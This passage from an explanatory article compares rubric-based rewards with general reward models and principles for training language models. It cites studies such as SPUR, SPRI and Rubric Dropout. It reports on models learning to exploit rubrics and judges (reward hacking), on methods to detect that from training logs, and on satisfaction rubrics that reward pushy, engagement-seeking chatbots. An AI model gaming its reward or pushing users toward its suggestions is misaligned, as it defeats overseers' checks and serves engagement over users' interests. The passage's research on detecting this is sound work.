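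The same three models judged with and without the rubric, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal. A bias towards long answers can't explain it either, since the panel preferred the shorter ones. But no people compared the answers, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion and the damage is only a correlation. To test whether that emphasis causes the damage, someone could train a second model on the same rubrics with more weight on avoiding faults.

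Researchers have proposed defences for different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, as in step 6. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. It tracks exploitation by counting the criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge does not. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a known bias to see when a model begins to exploit it, and tests whether an AI agent can detect this from the training logs.

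### The case for general measures

All this work is expensive, and a general measure avoids most of it. A general reward model can learn from preference pairs on every subject, so a small tutoring company benefits from far more data than it could collect itself. Written principles cost even less. Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses one fixed set of principles for all tasks. General measures also let researchers compare models across fields, whereas a score of 0.8 on a printer rubric can't be compared with 0.8 on a tutoring rubric.

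The evidence on accuracy depends on the kind of general measure. In the SPUR study, Lin and colleagues also predicted satisfaction with a public reward model and with GPT-4 without a rubric. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4 without a rubric | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |

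The reward model did badly, but it was small and was trained to rank answers rather than recognise satisfied users. GPT-4 without a rubric almost matched SPUR on SGD, a dataset of conversations with virtual assistants. Current models might need a rubric less, though we can't tell from this study.

A narrow rubric can also be worse than a general one. *SPRI* (2025) found that language models' scores often matched human ratings better with a broad, general rubric than with one organised by domain. Guidance written for each case worked better than either. SPRI generates this guidance automatically from only three expert examples, and its correlation with human ratings was 12% higher on average than the general rubric's. So the advantage came from fitting the criteria to the case, and a domain label such as "medicine" may be too broad for that.

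Gunjal and colleagues also tried training with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than training with rubrics written for each prompt, because the generic list left out what particular questions required.

General judgements can still reveal damage that a rubric misses, as the comparison without a rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. A developer can train on specific criteria and keep a general comparison, preferably by people, as a check that is not part of the reward.

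The objection about whose interests a measure serves is harder to answer with data. SPUR's Copilot rubric counts having a long conversation and accepting the chatbot's suggestions without "challenging it" as signs of satisfaction. Satisfied users may do both, but both also suit a company that wants people to stay longer and do as the chatbot suggests. General measures have the same weakness when they come from users' immediate reactions, as GPT-4o's thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal did.

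The choice of outcome in step 1 matters most here. If a hotel-booking company counts accepted suggestions, it rewards its chatbot for being pushy. Counting bookings that customers neither cancel nor complain about does more to reward suggesting a hotel that suits them, although a booking where the customer unknowingly overpaid would still count as a success.
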